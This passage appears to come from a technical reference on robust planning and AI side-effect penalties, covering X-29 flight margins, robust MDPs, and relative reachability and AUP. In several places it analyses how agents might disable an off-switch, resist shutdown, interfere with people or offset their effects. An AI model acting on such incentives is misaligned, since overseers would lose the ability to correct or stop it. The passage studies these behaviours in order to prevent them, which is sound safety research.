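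The X-29 team measured the aircraft's gain and phase margins in flight. *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane* (Gera, 1986) reports that an uncorrected pitch error could double in 140 milliseconds. At each new flight condition, the pilot moved the stick back and forth at a range of frequencies, and instruments sent the signals to the ground. All the pitch feedback passed through a single point in the controller, so engineers could calculate both margins from the loop gain there. In the early flights, the measured margins were within 1.5 decibels and 3 degrees of the predictions.

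The team didn't rely on how the aircraft appeared to respond because, as Gera's comparison also shows, a 25 percent change in loop gain was much easier to see in the frequency response than in a record of the aircraft's motion over time. If flight data differed unexpectedly from the prediction, the team stopped extending the range of flight conditions until it understood why. *Dynamic stability and handling qualities tests* (Gera and Bosworth, 1987) describes the measurement method. Stein notes that the measured loop was remarkably close to the one he had derived from Bode's integral.

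The measurements later let the team trade some robustness for performance. Bosworth and Cox (1989), in *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*, explain that the original designers had limited how quickly the aircraft could pitch because they didn't trust their models, and pilots found it sluggish. The designers had given up performance for robustness, as planners do when they guard against wrong probabilities. Once flight data had confirmed or corrected the models, engineers retuned the controller at two flight conditions and doubled the pitch acceleration. Their optimisation program heavily penalised any design with less than 6 decibels of gain margin or 40 degrees of phase margin.

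In flight, however, the retuned aircraft had a much smaller phase margin than predicted. Bosworth and Cox suspected that the strake flaps, control surfaces at the rear, were reaching their rate limit. Engineers had seen this sensitivity before at other conditions but had not fully understood it, and even their nonlinear simulation did not predict the effect. The model had matched the aircraft earlier, but with the old controller. Bosworth and Cox note that the lowest margins they accepted were well below what a production fighter would need.

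The team also restricted the conditions in which each aircraft could fly. The first X-29 was limited to an angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, of 21 degrees (NASA, 2021). The second went up to 67 degrees, but only after engineers had prepared it for a possible loss of control. *Flight Test of the X-29A at High Angle of Attack* (Bauer, Clarke and Burken, 1995) describes a tail parachute for recovering from spins and new control laws to make spins less likely. Some controller gains that stabilised the linear models failed in nonlinear simulation because the ailerons hit their rate limit, so the engineers accepted lower gains and some rocking of the wings.

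On ordinary flights, the aircraft switched automatically to its backup controller if the digital controller commanded implausibly fast control-surface movements. Simulation showed that the backup could barely recover the aircraft at high angles of attack, so the engineers disabled the automatic switch for those flights and left the choice to the pilot. A backup controller needs its own tested flight range, and the X-29's did not cover the conditions in which the second aircraft was most likely to need a backup.

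Measured margins can justify relaxing a restriction. FlightGlobal reports that testers of the X-36, a small-scale model of a highly unstable tailless fighter, had planned to limit the angle of attack to 15 degrees in the first phase. The margins were better than predicted, so they flew to 20 degrees. A program that computed the margins during flight helped them finish the phase in record time.

A restriction also has to be hard to ignore, and the same is true of the limits developers place on the authority of AI agents. Stein's example is the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, which was stable at full power but unstable at low power. Written rules prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts of heat. On the night of the 1986 accident, the operators ran the reactor at about 200 megawatts and twice disabled automatic shutdown circuits. When the reactor's power began to rise uncontrollably, the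 control rods entered at their maximum speed, which was too slow. Stein thought the automatic system would have had time to shut the reactor down if the operators had been unable to disable those circuits.

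## Planning for the worst case in a Markov decision process

The X-29's engineers could measure the aircraft in flight and relax their limits when the data justified it. A program that plans in a Markov decision process usually has to act on estimated probabilities before anyone has checked them. Worst-case design also works for such a program, as an example with a single choice can show.

Suppose a planner can take a safe action with reward 8 or a risky one with reward 10 if it succeeds and −20 if it fails. If the failure probability is p, the risky action has an expected reward of 10 − 30p. In the nominal model p is 0.05, so the expected reward is 8.5 and a planner that trusts the model takes the risky action. If p could be as high as 0.15, the risky action's expected reward could be as low as 5.5, so a worst-case planner chooses the safe action. If the nominal model is right, planning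 for the worst case loses 0.5 in expected reward. The two actions are equally good at p = 1/15, so the worst-case planner switches to the safe action once its uncertainty set includes any failure probability above 1/15.

Those numbers could come from a small experiment. Two failures in 40 trials give an estimated failure probability of 0.05, but with 95 percent confidence they rule out only probabilities above about 0.15. At the same failure rate, it would take more than 600 trials to bring that limit below 1 in 15. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes how to use past observations to build an uncertainty set that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence. The policy then achieves at least its worst-case value with at least that confidence, a result that Grand-Clément's (2026) lecture notes of the same title leave for readers to prove.

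### The robust Bellman equation

In an ordinary decision process, the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the nominal probabilities, for the best available action. This is the Bellman equation. The robust version adds a minimum:

v(s) = max over a of min over P in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ P(s′)·[r(s, a, s′) + γ·v(s′)].

The sum is over next states s′, and 𝒫(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s. In effect, an adversary sees the action and then picks the least favourable P from the set.

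To solve the equation, the planner starts from any guess for v, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the new values. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so 44 passes are enough to cut the error a hundredfold when γ = 0.9.

Grand-Clément traces the model back to 1973, but most of the theory dates from two journal articles of 2005. In *Robust dynamic programming*, the report behind one of them, Iyengar (2002) proved that the main results of ordinary dynamic programming carry over if the uncertainty set has a property he called rectangularity. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, were concerned that optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities that people estimate badly. Their conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition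 Matrices* (2003), had already given a method whose worst-case computation matches that of the ordinary equation.

### An adversary who chooses afresh in each state

An uncertainty set is *rectangular* if the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in any other, just as every permitted x in a rectangle can be paired with every permitted y. Rectangularity lets the planner compute the minimum separately in each state, which is why the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer.

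A rectangular set lets the adversary make choices that are impossible in combination. Suppose a drone makes a delivery and flies back in a steady wind whose direction the planner does not know. On each leg the planner can take the safe action, worth 8, or the risky one. The risky action now fails with probability 0.08 against the wind, which makes it worth 7.6, and 0.03 with the wind, which makes it worth 9.1. Taking the risky action on both legs is worth 16.7 whichever way the wind blows, compared with 16 for taking the safe action on both. But with a rectangular set, the adversary can reverse the wind between the legs, so that the drone flies against it both ways. Taking both risks then appears to be worth only 15.2, and the planner chooses the safe action on both legs. The disc of possible plants in the delay example also included impossible cases.

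A planner that accounted for the link between the two legs would in general face a much harder problem. Grand-Clément proves that, for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst-case value of a fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), non-rectangular sets also lack the Bellman equations whose errors shrink with each pass. Grand-Clément also includes the converse result that a convex uncertainty set must be rectangular if the robust Bellman equation is to give the right value for every reward function, starting point and discount.

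The value a planner can guarantee also depends on what the adversary may do within a single state. One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to a machine with two buttons. One button leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to an empty room, but the planner does not know which is which. After visiting either room, it returns to the buttons. The discount factor here is γ = 0.9.

| What the adversary may do | Best guaranteed value |
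|---|---|
| Choose the wiring once | 4.29 |
| Rewire the buttons before every press | 2.37 |
| Decide separately for each button where it leads | 0 |

If the wiring stays the same, the planner presses a button at random, sees where it leads, and can choose the right button from then on. If the adversary can rewire the machine, what the planner learned is useless and it can do no better than choose at random every time. If the adversary decides separately for each button, it can make both lead to the empty room. The robust Bellman equation above allows this because it gives every action its own uncertainty set. A planner that uses it has no reason to run experiments, even when one experiment would settle the question.

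### Making the adversary pay

An upper limit of 0.15 treats a failure probability of 0.149 as fully possible and one of 0.151 as impossible. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought ideas from robust control into economics, use a softer rule. Their adversary may choose any distribution Q but pays for departing from the nominal distribution P. The payment is θ times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

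KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(i)·log[Q(i)/P(i)],

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If V is the payoff, the adversary's best choice gives

min over Q of {E_Q[V] + θ·KL(Q‖P)} = −θ·log E_P[exp(−V/θ)].

The adversary multiplies the nominal probability of each outcome by exp(−V/θ), which grows exponentially as the outcome gets worse, and then rescales the results to sum to one. For the risky action, which has a nominal failure probability of 0.05, this gives the following values.

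| θ | Value of the risky action | Failure probability the adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 8.50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 8.27 | 0.066 |
| 51 | 8.00 | 0.086 |
| 10 | 3.30 | 0.51 |

The planner switches to the safe action when θ falls below about 51. As θ approaches zero, the value approaches −20, however unlikely failure is. A θ of 10 is far too cautious for someone who has seen 2 failures in 40 trials, because it means planning for a failure probability of 0.51, which is not credible given those data. Hansen and Sargent suggest setting θ so that the adversary's model would be hard to distinguish from the nominal one using the available data.

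Grand-Clément covers the same formula under the name *entropic risk measure*. A planner that trusts the model completely but dislikes risk in a particular way would rank the actions identically, so an observer can't tell from the planner's choices alone whether it distrusts its model or dislikes risk.

The formula gives no protection against outcomes that the nominal model treats as impossible, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. If the nominal model did not include failure, the risky action would be worth 10 at every θ. A designer who worries about unmodeled dynamics therefore has to either give the missing outcome some probability in the nominal model or use an uncertainty set that lets the adversary add it.

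### Regularized policies and their adversaries

Reinforcement learning algorithms, including those used to train language models, often subtract a term called a *regularizer* from the reward to penalize the agent for acting too predictably or for departing from a reference policy. Designers mostly add regularizers to make training more stable or keep the agent exploring, but a regularized policy is also the best reply to a certain kind of adversary.

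Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work this out for an agent that maximises

E[r] − (1/β)·KL(π‖π₀),

where π is the agent's policy, π₀ is the reference policy, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The same policy is optimal against an adversary who can subtract an amount Δr(a) from the reward of each action, provided that in every state

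Σ π₀(a)·exp(β·Δr(a)) ≤ 1.

Under this condition the adversary can lower some rewards only if it raises others.

In the earlier choice between a risky action worth 8.5 and a safe one worth 8, with β = 1 and a reference policy that picks each action half the time, the regularized agent takes the risky action 62 percent of the time. The adversary's best reply is to lower the risky reward by 0.22 and raise the safe one by 0.28. Both actions are then worth 8.28, so the agent can't gain by changing how often it takes each one. Its policy earns at least 8.28 on average under every reward function in the adversary's set.

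This guarantee doesn't cover the error in the original example, because the adversary can't lower one reward and leave the other unchanged, whatever the value of β. If the failure probability is really 0.15, the risky action is worth 5.5, the safe one is still worth 8, and the regularized agent earns only 6.4.

The guarantee can also fail to apply when the objective leaves something out. The parcel robot gets a reward of 6 for the direct route, which breaks the vase, and 4 for going around. With the same regularizer, it takes the direct route 88 percent of the time. If people count the vase as a loss of 5, only the direct route's reward changes, and the guarantee does not apply. A designer could instead list two reward functions, one with the vase and one without, and plan for the worse of them. The robot would then go around. Grand-Clément shows that planning against uncertain rewards is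 easier than planning against uncertain probabilities, because a policy's value is linear in the rewards. But a designer who has thought of the vase can also just add it to the objective.

Brekelmans and colleagues compare their equivalences with related ones from several 2021 papers. Husain and colleagues showed that any convex regularizer corresponds to an adversary that changes rewards subject to a matching penalty. Derman and colleagues started from the adversary and derived the regularizer. If the adversary can add any vector of length α to the rewards in a state, it can lower the policy's average reward by α times the length of the vector of action probabilities. That length is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and 0.71 for an even split between two, so the regularizer favours mixing actions. If the adversary can also change the transition probabilities, the regularizer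 must also depend on the value function.

| What the planner uses | What the adversary changes | What limits the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty on departing from a reference policy | Rewards | It must offset decreases with increases |
| Penalty on the length of the action-probability vector | Rewards | The total change has a maximum length |
| Length penalty that also depends on the value function | Rewards and transition probabilities | Both changes have a maximum length |
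| −θ·log E[exp(−V/θ)] | Transition probabilities | It pays θ per unit of KL divergence |

Eysenbach and Levine found that a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how random the policy is, gives some robustness to changes in dynamics as well as in rewards. An entropy bonus leads to the same policy as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, but the two objectives differ by a constant. Brekelmans and colleagues show that this constant changes which rewards the robustness guarantee covers. Eysenbach and Levine's plots had suggested that their agent was not robust even to the reward it trained on, and that stronger regularization might make it less robust. Both conclusions reverse when the KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus.

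A regularized policy is optimal against some adversary, but Brekelmans and colleagues can find a worst-case change of rewards for any random policy, so this result is useful only if the adversary resembles an error that somebody expects. In their grid world, an agent gets 5 points for reaching a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. Next to the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water, a change that few designers would have chosen to guard against.

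### What robustness costs

In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim measured how much value is lost by planning cautiously. In one example, a packer chooses from 200 items to fit within a weight limit, but each item's weight may be off by up to 10 percent. A packer who allows for every item being as heavy as possible gives up 5.5 percent of the value. One who allows for about 37 items at their heaviest gives up 1.5 percent and has less than a 0.6 percent chance of exceeding the limit. That probability assumes the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, so it would not hold if a faulty scale read every item 10 percent too light.

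Planners can give the adversary a similar budget. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Grand-Clément describes, the adversary may depart from the nominal probabilities at most k times. The planner adds the number of past departures to the state, which multiplies the number of states by at most k + 1. If the drone's nominal failure probability is 0.03 on both legs and the adversary may raise it to 0.08 once, the guaranteed value of taking both risks is 16.7 again, and the planner takes them. But the planner has to know when a departure has happened, and it can't tell from a single failed flight.

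Recent experiments show that the trade-off between worst-case and nominal cost varies. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (2026) compares robust and ordinary controllers on random linear plants, ten for each number of state variables. With two variables, one robust setting lowered the worst cost by 0.080 and raised the nominal cost by 0.008, a tenth as much. With five variables, another setting lowered the worst cost by 0.227 but raised the nominal cost by 0.090. *Distributionally Robust Linear Quadratic Gaussian Regulator with Stationary Distributions* (2024) reports a similar trade-off for an inverted pendulum with uncertain noise. The ordinary controller could do better when its assumed noise was accurate, but the robust one avoided the very bad runs.

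The alternative to robust design is *certainty equivalence*, which means fitting a model to data and then designing as if it were exactly right. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) proved that when the model error ε is small, the LQR cost of this approach exceeds the optimum by at most a constant times ε². The corresponding bound for a robust method published earlier by Dean and colleagues was proportional to ε. Since ε usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, a hundred times more data cuts the certainty-equivalent bound by a factor of 100 and the robust bound by a factor of 10.

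The square arises because the cost curve is flat at its minimum, so a controller that is slightly off adds almost nothing to the cost. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) uses a plant that makes this easy to calculate, in which each new state is 1.05 times the old one plus the control and some noise. In the next table, the cost weights the squares of the state and the control equally, and the designer knows everything except the number 1.05.

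| Estimate of 1.05 | Extra cost of trusting the estimate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.35% |
| 0.95 | 1.4% |
| 0.85 | 5.9% |
| 0.55 | 49% |
| 0.08 | No limit, because the loop is unstable |

In the first three rows, the extra cost roughly quadruples each time the error doubles. The last row shows the danger of a bad estimate. The 2025 paper gives a case in which such an estimate leads to a control of only −0.0424 times the state, which is too weak to stabilize the plant. A robust design over any range between 0.3 and 1.8 that includes the true value does stabilize it.

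Mania and colleagues say that certainty equivalence is safe only when the error is much smaller than the robust method can tolerate, and they recommend robustness when uncertainty is moderate. They also prove a quadratic bound for LQG. Doyle's 1978 plant shows how small the error may have to be, since an actuator 0.01 percent too strong can destabilize it. *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) extends the quadratic bound to further LQR problems, again only within a limited radius around the true model. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) notes that earlier methods of this kind needed either a controller that already stabilized the plant or extremely small initial errors.

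Worst-case design does not necessarily perform worse when errors are small. The linear bound applies to one robust method, and other worst-case designs can do better. Suppose the estimate in the one-variable plant is 0.95 and the designer minimises the worst cost over the range from 0.85 to 1.05. If the estimate is exactly right, the cost is 1.2 percent higher than if the designer had trusted it. With a range half as wide, the increase is 0.3 percent, so in this example it is also quadratic in the width of the range. All these bounds assume that the model has the right form and that only its coefficients are wrong. They don't cover an omitted lag like the one that caused Rohrs's adaptive controllers to fail.

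A planner that chooses between separate actions has no flat minimum to rely on. If it uses the estimate of 0.05 and takes the risky action, it loses nothing as long as the true failure probability is below 1 in 15. It loses 0.3 for every percentage point above that.

### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian planner would assign a probability to each possible failure rate and maximise the average payoff. To a Bayesian, worst-case design ignores evidence, because it gives the same decision whether a failure rate of 0.15 is the most likely value or barely credible. The decision can depend entirely on where somebody drew the edge of the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément's results show that, for a convex rectangular set, the robust policy is optimal for the least favourable model in the set. The robust planner therefore acts like a Bayesian who is certain that the failure rate is 0.15, even though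 2 failures in 40 trials suggest a rate near 0.05.

A Bayesian planner also benefits from learning. Given even odds on how the two-button machine is wired, it presses one button, learns the wiring and earns 4.29. A robust planner whose adversary can rewire the machine is guaranteed 2.37 and learns nothing useful.

Defenders of worst-case design reply that the Bayesian answer depends on a *prior*, the probabilities assigned before seeing any data, and that people often have no good reason to prefer one prior to another. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, the average failure rate after the 40 trials is 0.071, the risky action is worth 7.86, and the planner plays safe. Jeffreys's prior, another standard default, gives 0.061 and 8.17, and the planner takes the risk. A worst-case guarantee needs no prior, but it needs a set that contains the truth, and choosing that set also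 takes judgment.

The reply is strongest when data are scarce and a mistake would be serious. With several hundred trials, the two priors would give nearly the same estimate, and a planner that still used 0.15 would be ignoring data. The rewiring adversary is also hard to justify for a machine that nobody can touch, but reasonable if the environment changes between visits or contains people who respond to the planner's behaviour.

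The dispute hardly matters for some decisions. An unstable control loop has unlimited long-run loss, so a Bayesian will also reject a controller if they give any positive probability to a plant it fails to stabilize.

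## Penalties on impact: relative reachability and attainable utility

Worst-case planning over reward functions protects only what somebody has listed, and researchers designed impact penalties to protect the rest. The main proposals, published between 2018 and 2020, lower an agent's reward when its actions change what it could do afterwards. Breaking a vase, for example, reduces the agent's reward because it can no longer do anything that requires the vase.

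### What an incomplete objective can cost

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse a world in which people care about several attributes that compete for limited resources, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. In one example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, but include only the first two in its objective. The true value is the sum of the four attributes, and limits on attention keep the sum of their squares at or below 100.

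Suppose the system starts with the values in the first row of this table and no attribute can fall below zero.

| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.7 | 3.7 | 6 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Best possible | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Written objective fully optimized | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

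At first the system can raise revenue and engagement without hurting anything else. After that, it can raise them only by lowering diversity and well-being, and if it keeps going, the overall outcome ends up worse than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every attribute left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and limited resources prevent gains elsewhere from making up for it.

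A rule against changing diversity or well-being would stop the system at the second row, close to the best possible value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see their results as theoretical support for avoiding impact and for letting people revise the objective as the system works. But to follow such a rule, the system has to measure diversity and well-being even though its objective gives them no weight.

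Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that score only outcomes in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with such an objective tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. An impact penalty instead lowers the agent's score for large effects, without limiting its capability.

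### Counting what the agent could still do

The parcel robot scores 6 points if it takes the direct route and breaks the vase, and 4 if it goes around. The simple penalty from that example counted displaced objects, so it penalized the delivered parcel and the broken vase equally, even though the robot can undo only the delivery.

One way to use this difference is to penalize the agent when it can no longer get back to the baseline state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that this penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act. Breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one, and an agent that has to break eggs for an omelette has no further reason to be careful. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, counts how many states the agent has put out of reach:

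d(s, s′) = (1/N) · Σ max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

Here s is the actual state, s′ the baseline state, and the sum runs over all N possible states x. In the simplest version, reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.

If we ignore the robot's position, its world has four states, since the parcel can be in either place and the vase can be intact or broken. The robot can reach all four while the vase is intact but only two once it is broken, so d is 0.5 for breaking it. The direct route now scores 6 − 0.5λ and the longer one still scores 4, so the robot takes the longer one for any λ above 4. No value of λ stops the delivery, because moving the parcel makes no state unreachable.

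*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, replaces the states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

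where ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The 2019 version also divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

Suppose each route is a single action and the robot has two auxiliary goals, putting flowers in the vase and having the parcel in its original place, each currently worth 10. The direct route lowers the value of the flower goal to 0 and that of the parcel goal to 9, since returning the parcel takes time, so this route scores 6 − 11λ. The longer route lowers only the parcel goal, also to 9, and scores 4 − λ. The robot therefore takes the longer route if λ is between 0.2 and 4. When the penalty counted displaced objects, the range was 2 to 4.

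The auxiliary goals need not be things people want. Turner and colleagues mostly generated them at random, reasoning that an action that ruins many arbitrary goals will probably ruin the right one too. AUP also penalizes increases in what the agent could achieve. If doing nothing would lead to someone switching the agent off, disabling the switch raises the attainable value of almost every goal, so a penalty on decreases alone would not discourage the agent from disabling it.

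Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. They add a bonus for being able to do it:

bonus(s) = β · Σ F(i) · E[γ^Nᵢ(s)].

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete that task from state s. The agent collects the full bonus when the current task ends, and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each earlier step. If reaching each of the four states of the parcel robot's world is an equally likely future task, breaking the vase makes half of these tasks impossible.

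This bonus can give the agent an incentive to interfere with people. When a person eats a meal, some future tasks become impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. The 2020 paper removes this incentive by comparing the agent with a hypothetical one that did nothing during the current task. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both could have completed it, so it gains nothing by preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. In a deterministic environment, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

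### Baselines and offsetting

All of these methods compare what happened with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can create bad incentives. Suppose the baseline is the starting state, in which a dish of sushi is moving along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

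With the *inaction baseline*, the agent compares the present with the state that would exist if it had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in both, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Suppose instead that the task is to rescue a vase that will fall off the end of the belt. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent pays a penalty for as long as the rescued vase stays whole. To avoid that penalty, it can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

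Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to prevent it. At each step, the agent compares its action with doing nothing at that step only. It is penalized for the rescue once and gains nothing by undoing it. But some effects are delayed. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, so the agent has to simulate doing nothing for several more steps after each alternative and compare the results.

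These simulations can still go wrong, as the 2020 paper shows with another vase example. An agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. Closing the door earns no reward, and AUP even penalizes it, because it makes the vase more useful than it would have been by default. Krakovna and colleagues recommend going back to the baseline of inaction from the start of the task, which gives the agent a reason to close the door.

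Lindner and colleagues conclude that the problem of offsetting is unsolved. The existing baselines either allow both good offsetting, such as closing the door, and bad offsetting, such as returning the vase to the belt, or prevent both. Krakovna and colleagues had suggested allowing all offsetting and continuing to reward the agent for as long as its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this reward may be large enough to outweigh real side effects, that many tasks have no moment of completion, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to resist shutdown. They would use a causal graph to separate the consequences of a completed task, which the agent should leave alone, from the effects of the steps it took to get there, but this works only for tasks with a definite goal state.

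*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline for a penalty that applies only to harmful changes.

### Early experiments in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in 2018 on grids small enough for an agent to learn the value of every state separately. They scored the unwanted behaviour as 0 and the desired behaviour as 1. In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents that used relative reachability or AUP with the starting-state baseline scored 0, so a badly designed penalty was worse than none. In the world with the rescued vase, the agent with no penalty scored 0.98, and discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0. A third world had a box that the agent could push into a corner, where it would get stuck, or push out of the way by taking a slightly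 longer route. Agents that used relative reachability or AUP took the longer route with every baseline.

The experiments tested each penalty at eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the weight that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. The results therefore show that a good weight exists in these worlds. A designer who could compute the hidden measure to choose a weight this way would not need the penalty, because they could train the agent on the measure directly.

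The 2019 AUP paper used five grid worlds and 30 random auxiliary goals. The next table shows which agents got the best outcome in each world. All the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, except the one with no penalty and the one marked "learned".

| Agent | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping a person | Leaves off-switch alone | Keeps rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
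|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| AUP | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, learned without a model | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction baseline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, decreases only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and also penalized increases, so the table mostly compares those two choices. Five random auxiliary goals were enough in the crate world. With λ above 1, the agent never finished its task, because reaching the goal ended the episode and the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. The scaled penalty was then exactly λ, which made the net reward, 1 − λ, negative.

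In their 2020 future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the bonus the largest weight that still let the agent earn the full task reward, a method a real designer could copy. Without the bonus, the agent caused one side effect per episode in the vase and box worlds and two in a puzzle with two boxes. Calculating the bonus exactly eliminated these side effects but ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural-network approximation could handle that puzzle, and it cut side effects from 3 per episode to 1.04 with a weight that preserved at least 90 percent of the task reward. In the easier worlds, the approximation left between 0.12 and 0.53 side effects per episode.

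The largest of these early tests used SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, die and spread by simple rules. It has billions of states, and an agent can disturb a pattern by walking near it. The agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the side-effect score measures damage to green cells that its reward ignores. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) compares AUP with an agent trained by the same learning algorithm on the task reward alone. AUP uses a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derives from random exploration with no information about green cells.

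| SafeLife task | Side effects with AUP, relative to no penalty | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of the unpenalized agent's |

A cruder penalty, on any difference from the starting state, prevented more damage than AUP in the second and third tasks but earned less reward. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, it usually earned nothing. Surprisingly, AUP sometimes raised the task reward. Turner and colleagues suspect the penalty happened to guide learning in a useful direction. They could not explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one. Results also varied with the set of levels used for training. In a second experiment on the first task,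 AUP kept 98 percent of the reward but left just over half of the side effects.

### AUP as worst-case design

AUP can be rewritten as a worst-case problem of the kind that robust planners solve. (The derivation is this reference's own.) Write ΔQᵢ for Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅), the change that an action makes to auxiliary goal i. At each step,

R − λ·Σ|ΔQᵢ| = min of R + Σ cᵢ·ΔQᵢ, over all coefficients with |cᵢ| ≤ λ.

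We can check this one goal at a time. The smallest value of cᵢ·ΔQᵢ comes from setting cᵢ to −λ when ΔQᵢ is positive and to +λ when ΔQᵢ is negative. Either way, the result is −λ·|ΔQᵢ|.

The right-hand side describes a designer who believes that the written reward R omits some weighted combination of the auxiliary goals. The designer doesn't know the weights or even their signs, only that none exceeds λ in magnitude. An AUP agent takes the action that does best under the least favourable weights. λ is therefore the size of the uncertainty set, which makes precise the 2019 paper's remark that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks R might be. For the parcel robot with λ = 1, the worst weights are +1 for both goals. With these weights, the direct route scores 6 − 11 = −5 and the longer route scores 4 − 1 = 3.

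Relative reachability fits the same pattern, with states in place of goals and weights between zero and a positive limit. It assumes that people may value an option but never object to the agent having it, so it does nothing to stop an agent from disabling its off-switch.

The adversary in this formula picks new weights for every action, like the wind that reversed between the drone's two flights. If the weights are instead unknown but fixed, and we ignore discounting, opening the front door lowers the value of the flower goal by 10 and closing it raises the value by 10. These effects cancel whatever the weight is, so the agent closes the door. But the effects of rescuing a vase from the belt and putting it back would also cancel, so bad offsetting returns. Limiting the fixed weights to positive values removes the incentive to put the vase back, since the worst case for a gain is then a weight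 of zero, but it also removes the protection for the off-switch.

The worst case covers only values that the auxiliary goals can express. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options. A robot that locks a room and keeps the key loses almost nothing by this measure, even if the people who live there can no longer get in.

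A second limit is that the agent computes ΔQᵢ with its own model of the world. An effect missing from that model has a ΔQᵢ of zero, so it adds nothing to the penalty, whatever the coefficient. AUP therefore gives the parcel robot no warning of the loose floorboard either. Raising λ enlarges the set of possible objectives, but the agent still considers only one possible world. The 2019 experiments did not reveal this problem because they used perfect models. It matters most when the model cannot represent the harm at all.

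### Caution from uncertainty about the objective

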